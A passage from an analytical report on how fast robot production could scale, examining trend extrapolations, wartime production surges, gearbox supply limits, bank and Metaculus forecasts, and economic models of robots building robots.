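| Holson's first 15 everyday robot tasks | September to December 2025 | Physical Intelligence demonstrated 10 |
| Holson's second, harder set | January to about August 2026 | No announced successes |

On these figures, software improved about five times as fast as self-driving. But driving doesn't involve handling objects, and Tesla's system is only one of several. The software figure is also uncertain. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 as a whole, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its newer test.

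How long a skill takes to reach software's present level depends on how fast it improves as well as how far behind it is. If a skill is 40 to 100 times behind but doubles every four months, as software does, it will reach that level in about two years. If it improves only as fast as Tesla's self-driving, it will take nine to eleven years. For robots' handling of objects, nobody has a good estimate of either the gap or the rate.

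Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, warns against extrapolating for tasks that AI can barely do. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do included neither programming nor mathematics, which later became two of AI's greatest strengths. For such tasks, Erdil prefers to start from the human brain, which shows that a solution exists, and ask how long developers might take to find learning algorithms as good as the brain's. In March 2025 he put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 10% or more. So even Erdil, who put forward the modern version of the paradox, treats the lag as temporary.

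### An economic model of the lag

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has modelled an economy in which AI can do any task, given enough computing power. The work done on each task is

work done = human labour + computing power ÷ computing cost of replacing one unit of labour

As computing power grows, machines take over all essential work, and the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives physical tasks a much higher cost than cognitive ones, and considers what happens if the cost of some essential physical tasks is infinite. In his version,

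output = (cognitive work)^(1−β) × (physical work)^β

where β, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much physical work matters to output. With an infinite cost, people do that physical work forever and their share of income settles at β. With a finite cost, they lose it once computing power has grown enough.

In Marc Bara's example, β is one half, and an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work. Machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. In between, workers receive half of all income.

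These dates are not reliable. Bara attributes his high computing estimate for physical tasks to Erdil's 2024 essay, but the estimate isn't in that essay. He puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10^22 operations per second, but starts the example from 10^22 per year, about 30 million times less. The example also has a workforce of only 500,000.

With the starting capacity corrected and the world's 3.6 billion workers used in the calculation, the takeover of physical work would take about 50 years at the example's growth rate of 22% a year. If computing power grew fourfold a year, roughly the pace Erdil expected in 2025, the takeover would take about seven years.

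The lag would be a law only if the cost were infinite for some essential task. Bara suggests that limits on energy or reaction time could make it infinite. But people already do all of these tasks with bodies that run on roughly 100 watts, so physics doesn't rule out a machine that does them too, though building one could still take decades.

The model also contains no robots. It converts computing power directly into physical work, as if every AI already had a body, so the time needed to make motors, gearboxes and factories must be added to any date the model gives.

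## Forecasts from trends, past production surges and parts supply

Even with excellent software, new robots would have to be built in factories. Denain and Rivière estimated how quickly factories could expand if robots suddenly learned to do most manual work and money were no obstacle. They extended current trends, looked at how fast industries had grown in past emergencies, and worked out which parts would run out first.

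These forecasts assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. They leave out help from AI much smarter than people, and mostly leave out robots that build more robots. If either came early, the forecasts would be too low. If robots stayed as clumsy as they are now, the surge in demand would never come and the forecasts would be far too high.

### Extending the trend

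The simplest method assumes that output keeps doubling at its recent pace:

output in 2031 = output in 2025 × 2^(72 ÷ doubling time in months)

If humanoid production doubles every six months, it would double 12 times from 2025 to 2031, growing 4,096-fold from 16,000 to about 66 million a year. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for all five of Denain and Rivière's robot types.

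| Robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | Output in 2031 on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 66 million |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 12 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 950,000 |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 73 million |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 108 million |

Denain and Rivière's own figures for 2031 are higher for every type they list, at about 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. These appear to be totals of everything built up to then. Adding up each year's production along the trend gives about 325 million drones, 600 million wheeled robots and 87 million humanoids by the end of 2031. The humanoid total falls to 77 million if output doubles every 6.1 months instead of every 6. Many of these robots would have worn out by 2031, so the totals overstate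 how many would still be in use.

There is reason to doubt the humanoid figure because output starts from a tiny base, buyers who put the robots to work are lacking, and factories would be making nearly as many humanoids as drones. But Denain and Rivière don't dismiss the trend. Humanoid output is growing faster than output of many other products did at a similar stage, and makers have barely begun to invest in automated production lines because demand hasn't required them.

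They trust the quadruped trend more because customers already buy quadrupeds for practical work and Chinese makers have cut prices to more than 90% below Boston Dynamics'. Slow trends can also speed up. Sales of robotic arms grew rapidly again in the 2010s, after a long plateau, when Chinese manufacturing expanded.

### The trend against 2026 shipments

If production kept doubling every six months, makers would build 64,000 humanoids in 2026. By Counterpoint's count, they shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months, so they would need to ship about 26,000 in the last quarter, up from 16,000 in the third. If shipments kept growing at their most recent pace, makers would ship about 20,000 in the fourth quarter and about 58,000 in the year. Shipments would then have doubled every six and a half months for the year as a whole, close to the trend, although growth within the year has slowed.

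Output at AgiBot, the largest maker, may have stopped growing for now. The company built its 10,000th humanoid by the end of March, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), its 15,000th in June, according to the Shanghai government, and its 20,000th by September. These milestones are about three months apart, which suggests steady output of about 5,000 a quarter. Most of the industry's recent growth came from other companies.

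Denain and Rivière had already allowed for a slowdown. In their main scenario, the humanoid doubling time lengthens to about nine months by the end of 2027, when factories would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were running at 64,000 a year. If they doubled every nine months from there, they would reach 200,000 a year at about the end of 2027, so shipments are on course to match this part of the scenario.

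### Production surges in war

A sudden leap in robot ability would create a demand shock. Denain and Rivière looked for past shocks that forced industries to make far more of some complicated product, and compared the annual growth multiplier for output before and after each shock. A multiplier of 2 means output doubles in a year. The last column shows the later multiplier divided by the earlier one.

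| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

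The past surges judged most comparable suggest that a shock speeds up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Planes, tanks and shells all fall in that range. Rubber lies far above it because the United States made almost none before the war. Even with government money, the industry took four years to build.

The drone row looks wrong for FPVs. Their output went from hobby workshops to millions a year, so it can't have grown only 1.32-fold annually, and Ukraine's FPV deliveries grew nearly 2.5-fold in 2025 alone. The figures would fit drones of all kinds, whose output grows about 1.29-fold a year on Denain and Rivière's trend. The acceleration for FPVs alone must have been much larger, so Denain and Rivière's range may be too cautious for simple machines that can be assembled in a workshop.

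Denain and Rivière apply the acceleration to each robot type's present growth. Quadruped output now multiplies by 2.3 a year. Speeding that up by 1.4 to 2.2 times gives 3.2 to 5.1 a year, or a doubling every five to seven months (they say five to eight). They expect a doubling every 10 to 16 months for drones, wheeled robots and arms. For humanoids, if the shock came at the end of 2027 and lasted three years, then

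output at end of 2030 = output at end of 2027 × (yearly multiplier × acceleration)³

A nine-month doubling time is a yearly multiplier of 2.52, so the low and high cases are

200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million a year
200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ ≈ 34 million a year

which Denain and Rivière round to between 10 and 30 million.

Multiplying the growth rates in this way may not be justified, because an industry that already more than doubles every year may have less room to speed up than one that was not growing. The American tank programme is the closest match, since it was growing 2.57-fold a year before the shock. At its wartime rate of 4.47-fold a year, humanoid output would reach about 18 million a year, in the middle of the range. At the Soviet tank rate, it would reach only 1.4 million.

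Wartime governments could also order car makers to build tanks, a power no robot company has. But machines that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than anything in the table, so investors might put in correspondingly more money. The list probably also favours successes, because people remember the surges that worked. Failed attempts to expand an industry would give lower numbers.

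### Factories and workers

Putting up a factory building is usually quicker than getting the production line inside it to work, because engineers have to install and test precision equipment and train staff. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take 6 to 9 months if money were not a constraint, though 10 to 12 months is more typical. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more. American companies could save time by converting car plants, as Ford did when it switched a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

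To estimate the floor space, Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, Agility's factory for its Digit robot. It covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year, which they cut to 6,000 because company targets tend to be optimistic. That gives about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot that car factories manage. For 10 million humanoids a year,

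10,000,000 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet

or about 10 square kilometres, roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. RoboFab itself now makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, between 12 and 40 times fewer than the estimate assumes. The reason may be weak demand, but nobody has yet run a humanoid factory at anything like the assumed density.

Denain and Rivière estimate that building these factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000, judging by battery and car plants. Agility expects to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and scaling that up by floor space gives nearly 800,000. Larger factories should need fewer people per robot, but the scaled-up figure is more than six times the top of Denain and Rivière's range. Even 800,000 workers would be only 0.02% of people employed worldwide, so a shortage of workers would hardly limit production. Still,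 anyone who wanted 10 million humanoids a year, including an AI system, would depend on a very large human workforce until robots could replace it.

Several companies now have more capacity than they use. The Norwegian-American company 1X opened a factory in May 2026 with a design capacity of about 10,000 humanoids a year, according to Interesting Engineering. Figure says its plant went from making one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. Running around the clock at that rate, the plant would make nearly 8,800 a year, but Figure had delivered only about 350 robots of that model when it made the claim. Tesla is further behind and was still installing its first production lines for Optimus in July. Musk called the robot the hardest product to scale up that Tesla had ever made, because it had no existing supply chain.

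### The reducer limit

The world already makes most robot parts in huge numbers. Factories produce 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them. Reducers, the gearboxes that give a joint its force, are scarcer. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them, depending on the design.

Denain and Rivière work out how many humanoids the world's present supply of each part could support:

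humanoids per year = world output of the part ÷ number of the part in each robot

For planetary reducers, that is 3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000.

| Reducer type | Typical joints | World output a year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids a year, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and other load-bearing joints | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

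Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's force and position, would run short next. Current supply of each would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, while current supply of servo motors would be enough for about 4.5 million a year.

A limit of 500,000 humanoids a year is about 30 times the 2025 output. Production would reach it around the start of 2028 on the six-month trend, and about a year later on the nine-month trend. The simple trend gives 66 million humanoids a year for 2031, which would require nearly 400 million planetary reducers, more than 130 times what the world makes now.

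The 500,000 figure assumes that every reducer goes to humanoids, but other machines need them too. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* uses a cruder rule, that a humanoid contains about as many components as four industrial arms. Factories installed about 500,000 arms in 2023, so redirecting all their parts would give only about 125,000 humanoids. The magazine still considers that enough for even the most optimistic near-term projections. Melonee Wise, a former chief product officer at Agility, told the magazine that demand was the bigger problem. Only about 9% of the humanoids Unitree sold in 2025 went into industrial use, according to Interesting Engineering, which is consistent with her view.

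Better hands would reduce the number of humanoids that can be built with the available reducers. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (powered joints) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think that designs like this could triple the number of reducers per robot. If each robot needed three times as many of all three types of reducer, present supply would be enough for only about 170,000 humanoids a year. Warehouse work doesn't need such hands, but repairing machinery might, so the shortage would be worst for the robots that an AI system would most need for its own upkeep.

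Suppliers can expand, though. Reducers need micrometre precision, far less than chips need, and factories can make them without clean rooms. Japanese companies still lead. Interesting Engineering reports that Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems has 80% to 85% of the market for strain wave reducers, against about 10% for China's Leaderdrive. Leaderdrive is investing in capacity for another million reducers a year, enough for about 83,000 humanoids a year at 12 per robot. Forecasters on Metaculus, which pools people's predictions, expect Chinese companies to make 67% of the world's high-precision reducers by the end of 2030, though only 11 people had made a forecast.

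Denain and Rivière think a reasonable minimum is for reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with suppliers' existing plans. This would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million a year.

Interesting Engineering describes magnets as the most acute weak point in the supply chain, because strong motors need neodymium magnets and China has about 90% of the world's capacity for processing them. The danger is more an export ban than a shortage, and a ban would mostly affect factories outside China, which already have higher costs. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that a robot arm costs 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China, and that parts with American labels still rely heavily on Chinese components and materials.

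### Output by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine the limits on factories and parts into forecast ranges for the end of 2030, three years after the assumed shock. The period is effectively closer to two years for humanoids and quadrupeds, because companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity.

| Yearly rate at end of 2030 | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very hard | From past surges alone |
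|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million | 10–30 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–20 million | Above 20 million | 15–60 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion | 150–600 million |

The lowest humanoid range, described as "clearly achievable", only requires suppliers and factories to roughly keep up with the present trend. If output kept doubling every nine months after 2027, without a shock, it would reach 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030.

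The figures are also yearly production rates, and the number of robots in existence would be smaller than the highest rates suggest. If output rose smoothly from 200,000 a year to 10 million, factories would have made about 7.5 million humanoids over the three years, or one for every 480 workers. Even if each did the work of four full-time employees, they would replace less than 1% of the world's labour.

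Drone production can expand sooner, because workshops can start assembling drones before anyone builds a large factory. Propellers, and possibly chips, would eventually run short. At 100 million a year, the lowest figure in the range, the world would make about six times as many drones as in 2025. If the shock came from civilian demand, most of the extra drones would presumably be for delivery, filming or farming, but makers have quickly turned similar parts into weapons during the war in Ukraine.

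Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, gives a much higher forecast of a billion humanoids a year within five years. He assumes that manufacturers convert existing industry, mainly car factories, which already process a comparable weight of material. He also assumes that robots cost about $100,000 each at 10,000 a year and that the cost falls 20% with each doubling of output, based on the history of solar panels. The cost would then drop below $10,000 once factories made about 13 million a year.

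The cost assumption is plausible. CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026) gives Unitree an average price of about $25,000 and a gross margin of roughly 60%, which implies that a robot already costs about $10,000 to make. But most of Unitree's robots are small, and one strong enough for factory work would cost more.

The output figure is much harder to accept. A billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times present production. Readers discussing *How quickly could robots scale up?* on the forum LessWrong raised a similar objection, that a robot has many more motors and joints than a car of the same weight. One also pointed out that people would still want cars, so not every car plant would convert. Another proposed taking the speed of industrial expansion in the Second World War and multiplying it by something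 like five to allow for a superintelligent AI in charge. The factor of five is a guess, but Denain and Rivière's assumption of ordinary human managers might matter a lot.

### Banks and market analysts

Banks and market-research firms mostly forecast sales without assuming a sudden leap in what robots can do. Their humanoid forecasts range from tens of thousands this year to billions by mid-century.

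| Forecaster | Year | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 2026 | 50,000 shipped (China) |
| Bank of America | 2026 | 90,000 shipped |
| Counterpoint | 2027 | Over 100,000 installed in total |
| Morgan Stanley | 2030 | 446,000 shipped a year (China) |
| Bank of America | 2030 | 1.2 million shipped a year |
| Omdia | Early 2030s | Over 1 million shipped a year |
| Goldman Sachs | 2035 | 1.4 million shipped a year |
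| Morgan Stanley | 2035 | 13 million in use |
| Morgan Stanley | 2050 | Over 1 billion in use |
| Bank of America | 2060 | 3 billion in use |

Some forecasts for 2026 have been too high and others too low. Morgan Stanley has twice raised its forecast for China, and its first was too low partly because its estimate for the previous year was low. Chang reports in *China leads the humanoid robot supply chain* that the bank's second forecast, 28,000 robots, represented growth of 133%, which implies only about 12,000 in 2025. According to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), the bank counts only sales to outside customers, not prototypes or robots that makers keep, so its figures should be somewhat lower than production counts.

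Bank of America's forecast for 2026 looks too high. Lichtenberg (2026), in *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*, reports that in March the bank expected 90,000 humanoid robots to ship that year. To reach that total, by Counterpoint's count, makers would have to ship another 52,000 in the fourth quarter, more than three times as many as in the third.

The Next Web (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley has also raised its forecast for 2030, from 262,000 Chinese shipments that year to 446,000. *Over 700,000 companies compete in China's robotics market*, by huabinoliver, reports that in June 2025 the bank expected China to have 252,000 humanoids in total by 2030. If both reports are accurate, within a year the bank came to expect nearly twice as many shipments in 2030 alone as the total number of humanoids it had expected China to have by then.

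Even the revised forecasts assume that growth will slow sharply. The current doubling time is six to nine months, but going from 50,000 in 2026 to 446,000 in 2030 implies a doubling time of 15 months, and Bank of America's path implies 13. The forecasts might be right, since young industries do slow down. But Counterpoint's forecast of 100,000 installations by 2027, reported by the Macao Government Information Bureau, is already close to certain to be met, because makers would reach that number by the middle of 2027 even if shipments stayed at their level of the third quarter of 2026.

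In January 2024, Goldman Sachs raised its forecast for 2035 shipments fourfold, to 1.4 million robots a year, and its estimate of the market's value from $6 billion to $38 billion. From the 2026 level, shipments would have to double only every two years to reach that forecast. Dividing the value by the shipments gives $27,000 per robot, so Interesting Engineering is mistaken in saying that the forecast implies a price in the high five figures or more.

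Forecasts of the robot market's value vary even more than forecasts of robot numbers. The consultancy Bain found projections for 2035 ranging from $38 billion to more than $200 billion. Some include only machine sales, while others add rental, software and maintenance, and some rely on households and care homes buying robots in large numbers.

The forecasts for 2050 and beyond start from how much human work there is to replace. According to Maliarenko, an investment journalist, Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley sizes the opportunity by multiplying a global workforce of about 4 billion by $10,000 to get $40 trillion. This estimates what robots might be worth if they could do everyone's job, but not how soon anyone could build them. Bank of America bases its forecast of 3 billion robots on ageing populations and labour shortages. If each robot lasted ten years, factories would have to make 300 million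 a year just to replace the ones that wore out.

The two banks also disagree about what the robots would do. Bank of America puts 62% of them in homes, while Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* puts about 90% in repetitive industrial and commercial work. Morgan Stanley expects fairly slow adoption until the mid-2030s, with 13 million humanoids in use by 2035, according to OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley*.

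Banks have a reason to describe the humanoid market as large, because they earn fees when companies sell shares and several humanoid makers have been preparing to do so. Investors have already bought shares at prices that reflect optimistic forecasts. *Robots* (2026), by Activant Capital, itself an investment firm, notes that Figure's $39 billion valuation was higher than both Goldman's forecast for the whole humanoid market in 2035 and the roughly $36 billion market value of FANUC, which had installed more than a million industrial robots.

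Sceptics have also made mistakes. State of AI, a yearly review of the field, concluded that it had been right about humanoids as a product but wrong about investment in them, which roughly doubled to about $3 billion in 2025. Brooks makes a more lasting objection, that people wrongly expect supply chains, deployment and customer support to grow by themselves once a machine works. He argues that getting something to work at scale is far harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

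### Metaculus

Metaculus forecasters have no shares to sell, but very few have answered the questions about robots. In Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 17 people gave a median of 4.7 million humanoids sold for housework before 2031, with the middle half of forecasts between 1.6 and 11.3 million. The median later fell to about 3.5 million, with 23 forecasters. That still looks much too high. On the smooth path to 10 million a year, factories would have made only about 7.5 million humanoids for all uses by the end of 2030, and Morgan Stanley expects most early robots to work in industry.

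Forecasters on Metaculus give a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030, up from 45% earlier. The question, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, has been answered by 112 people.

Epoch AI wrote a series of questions with Metaculus to go with Denain and Rivière's work. On a few of them, the Metaculus forecasts were:

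| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Someone launches a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031 | 60% | 21 |
| Russia or Ukraine deploys a million ground robots in one year before 2031 | 25% | 40 |
| A robot on sale can build IKEA furniture on its own | November 2029 | 32 |
| A robot on sale can build a personal computer on its own | February 2030 | 23 |
| General-purpose robots can build a small house on their own | August 2032 | 16 |

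The forecast of a million ground robots by 2030 is bold. Forecasters expect Ukraine to deploy about 30,000 in 2026, so reaching a million would require the number to grow 2.4-fold each year for four years.

The dates for furniture and computers suggest that a demand shock at the end of 2027 would be early. A robot that can't yet assemble a bookcase is unlikely to set off a rush to replace manual workers, though robots that were merely good at warehouse work might start a smaller one. If the shock came at the end of 2029 instead, building factories would take much of 2030, and the surge that Denain and Rivière describe would run until the end of 2032. The surge would start from a larger base, since humanoid output doubling every nine months would reach about 1.3 million a year by the end of 2029 if reducer makers kept up.

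## Models of robots building more robots

The forecasts from trends, past surges and parts supply all assume that people run the factories. If robots could do that work too, each batch of robots would enlarge the workforce that built the next one. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies how very capable AI could change the world, try to work out how fast this could go in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They call it a rough research note and are not very confident in its methods.

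No single robot would have to copy itself. Forethought expects a network of factories in which machines make parts for other machines, until the network as a whole can make everything it contains. The fleet would still grow by its output minus its retirements, but output would now depend on the size of the fleet:

output per year = k × fleet

Here each existing robot adds k robots a year, along with the equipment those new robots need. If few robots wear out, the fleet doubles in a year when k is 1 and in about seven years when k is 0.1.

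This loop barely operates today, because extra machines need extra people to run them. Binder notes that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

### Why physical growth would lag behind AI

Forethought expects AI to automate thinking work before physical work, partly because robot training data is lacking and partly because key thinking work, such as AI research, covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work does.

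Physical growth would also be slower once it began. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while Forethought guesses that robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency. Software can be copied almost instantly, but building the first million humanoid robots would take years even with a perfect design.

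Research by AI systems could grow much faster than the number of robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, estimates that this research could grow about 25-fold a year, doubling every two and a half months, once it matched the work of human researchers. A 2.5-fold increase would come from more computing hardware, multiplied by a tenfold increase from using the hardware more efficiently. At that rate, research by AI systems would grow more than 15,000-fold in three years, while a robot fleet that doubled every year would grow eightfold.

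### Estimating the first doubling

Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways. Both estimates start from the day when AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, using physical technology no better than today's, and neither includes a prediction of when that day will come.

One estimate compares what factories own with what they produce:

doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

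Physical capital means buildings and machines. Value added is the value of a factory's output minus the materials and services it buys. A factory worth $1 billion that adds $1 billion of value a year could, in principle, produce a copy of itself in a year. American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of capital to add $2.6 trillion in 2022, which gives about two years. (The published note prints the ratio upside down and gives billions instead of trillions, but its result is right.)

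Forethought then shortens its estimate of the doubling time from two years to about one. It assumes that very capable AI managers could cut that time by a factor of two to four, and that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of labour. The management factor is a guess, and the estimate would stay near two years without it.

The ratio also treats all manufacturing alike, although many American factories make food, medicines and other things that robots don't need. And it leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories. Mines and power stations would have to grow too, and power generation needs a lot of capital relative to its output.

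The other estimate asks how long a robot would take to earn its own price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot does three times as much by working around the clock, and twice as much again because AI directs it as well as the best workers, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000,

payback time = 100,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

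The robot's price, however, covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Companies usually spread a factory's cost over about ten years of production. If the fleet had to double in one year, the new factories would have to pay for themselves in one year, so the factory cost per robot would be ten times higher. With a doubling time of T years, the sum becomes

240,000 × T = other costs + factory costs × 10 ÷ T

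T is about 13 months if factories account for $20,000 of the robot's price, and about 19 months if they account for $50,000. Both fall within Forethought's revised range of one to two years, which also allows for the extra cost of building factories quickly.

Forethought then halves this range of doubling times, assuming that half of a robot's price pays for human thinking work that AI could do cheaply. But halving the price doesn't halve the doubling time, because factory costs largely determine it when growth is this fast. Removing $50,000 of other costs from the formula shortens the doubling time only from 13 months to 12, or from 19 to 17.

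Both methods therefore suggest one to two years, slightly longer than Forethought's "about one year". The note's appendix ends with "a few years", which doesn't match the note's earlier argument. Forethought adds that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years while demand was strong. Human workers made that growth possible, but each product was also a small part of the economy and could draw on the rest of it for parts and power.

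### Payback time and doubling time

A robot can pay for itself long before the robot fleet can double. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot doing work that would cost $30 an hour if a person did it. If the robot works around the clock, its work is worth about $260,000 a year, which covers its price in six weeks. But Binder estimates that an automated economy would take about a year to double.

Payback is short because the robot's owner buys the next robot from an economy that already has the factories, mines and power stations to make it. For the whole fleet to double, these have to double too. Suppose that each $100,000 robot needs another $300,000 of buildings, machines and power supply to work with, and that together they produce $240,000 of new equipment a year. They produce equipment worth the price of the robot in five months, but take 20 months to produce the $400,000 of equipment needed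 to double everything.

The time a robot takes to repay its cost also depends on wages. As robots multiplied, they would push down the price of the work they do, so payback would take longer even if factories made robots as fast as before.

### A model of the whole economy

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of articles, traces what each industry needs to buy from every other. Governments publish these purchases in input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

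Binder uses the American tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries. He adds the buildings and equipment that each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. If people consumed nothing and the economy reinvested everything,

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x is the list of every industry's yearly output, Ax is what production uses up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, Kx is all the equipment and buildings in use, and g is the growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest possible g.

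Suppose an economy has one industry, which needs 80 cents of equipment for each dollar of yearly output. Producing that dollar uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement equipment. That leaves 40 cents to invest, so the growth rate g is 0.40 ÷ 0.80 = 0.5 a year. Because this growth compounds continuously, the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ g, or about 17 months.

The table gives the doubling times for the full model. Each row adds a complication to the rows above it.

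| What the model includes | Factories keep today's hours | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months |
| Delays in building and installation | 18 months | 14 months |
| People consume about half of output | 36 months | 26 months |

The cost of robots has surprisingly little effect on the doubling time. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the doubling time in the table would rise from 11 months to about 18. Data from other rich countries give similar results. With free labour and today's working hours, the doubling time ranges from 1.0 to 1.8 years across 16 countries, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are unreliable.

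Binder's results agree with Forethought's, but the two analyses aren't fully independent. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of capital and value added, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments. Both analyses also rely on American statistics and assume that machines can do every job.

The doubling times in the table describe an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few makers of machine tools, so Binder expects total production to take several years to double the first time. Electricity production would double in about four years, then again in another two. Robot production would grow much faster, from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. Forethought expects instead that companies could speed up the start by switching existing factories to making robots. That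 is probably true for robot production, but less so for electricity, because power stations are already busy.

### Cheaper equipment and construction delays

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers how production methods could change in an economy with very cheap labour and no human workers to accommodate. Factories would need no offices or payroll departments. Companies would buy cheap equipment that wears out quickly, since durability matters little when growth is fast. They might also return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months.

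Construction delays make it hard to go much faster. In a simplified economy where every new piece of equipment takes d years to come into use,

g = a × e^(−g × d)

where a is the growth rate without any delay. If a is 0.8 a year, a six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from 10 months to 14. If better methods raise a tenfold, to 8 a year, the doubling time without delays is only one month, but with the same six-month delay it is three and a half. A tenfold improvement in productivity then makes growth only about four times faster.

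Some delays have physical causes. Concrete takes time to harden, and a new chip factory needs a long period of adjustment before most of its chips work. Binder's faster estimates already assume that AI cuts construction times to the shortest anyone has achieved and removes all regulatory delays.

### Learning curves

Robots would probably also become cheaper as factories made more of them. If a robot and the equipment around it cost half as much to make, the same factories could make twice as many, and the growth rate would double.

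Economists use learning curves to relate the cost of a product to the total number made. Forethought has no reliable curve for robots, so it uses other industries as a guide. Hardware makers have needed one to two and a half doublings of total production to halve their costs, and energy industries have needed two to ten. The American economy as a whole has needed about three, and Todd's assumption that robot costs fall 20% with each doubling implies about the same number. Forethought estimates that the robot fleet will double one to five times before the growth rate doubles.

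Suppose there are 10 million capable robots and the fleet takes one year to double. Seven doublings would produce 1.28 billion robots. If each worked as many hours as four full-time employees, together they would work more hours than all 3.6 billion people now employed. How long this takes depends on how quickly robot makers learn.

| Doublings before growth becomes twice as fast | Time for seven doublings | Length of the last doubling |
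|---|---|---|
| No learning | 7 years | 1 year |
| Five | 6 years | 6 months |
| Three | 4.75 years | 3 months |
| One | 2 years | 6 days |

If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the seventh takes three months. If learning never stopped, the doubling times would add up to six years, after which the fleet would be infinitely large. Something must therefore end the process, and in the fastest case construction delays would probably do so well before a doubling took six days.

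Learning also has to lower the cost of everything that robots need. Forethought acknowledges that if some essential equipment, such as power stations, gets cheaper more slowly than robots, it could hold back the rest.

Readers on LessWrong discussed whether a superintelligent AI would learn faster from each robot made. One of Forethought's authors expected a one-off gain, with the AI learning perhaps ten times as much from each robot but then following the same learning curve. The reader who raised the question replied that an AI might get some designs right on the first attempt, where people would need thousands of attempts. The author agreed that this could also make the curve steeper. There are no data to settle the question, since no superintelligent AI has run a factory.

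### The fastest possible doubling

Forethought uses biology to estimate an upper limit on how fast robot numbers could double. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are too simple to build an economy, so Forethought considers animals with brains. In warm conditions a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in a week, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a fly population can double in about a day. A rat population takes about six weeks. Forethought concludes that robots might eventually double in days or weeks, probably with very small machines.

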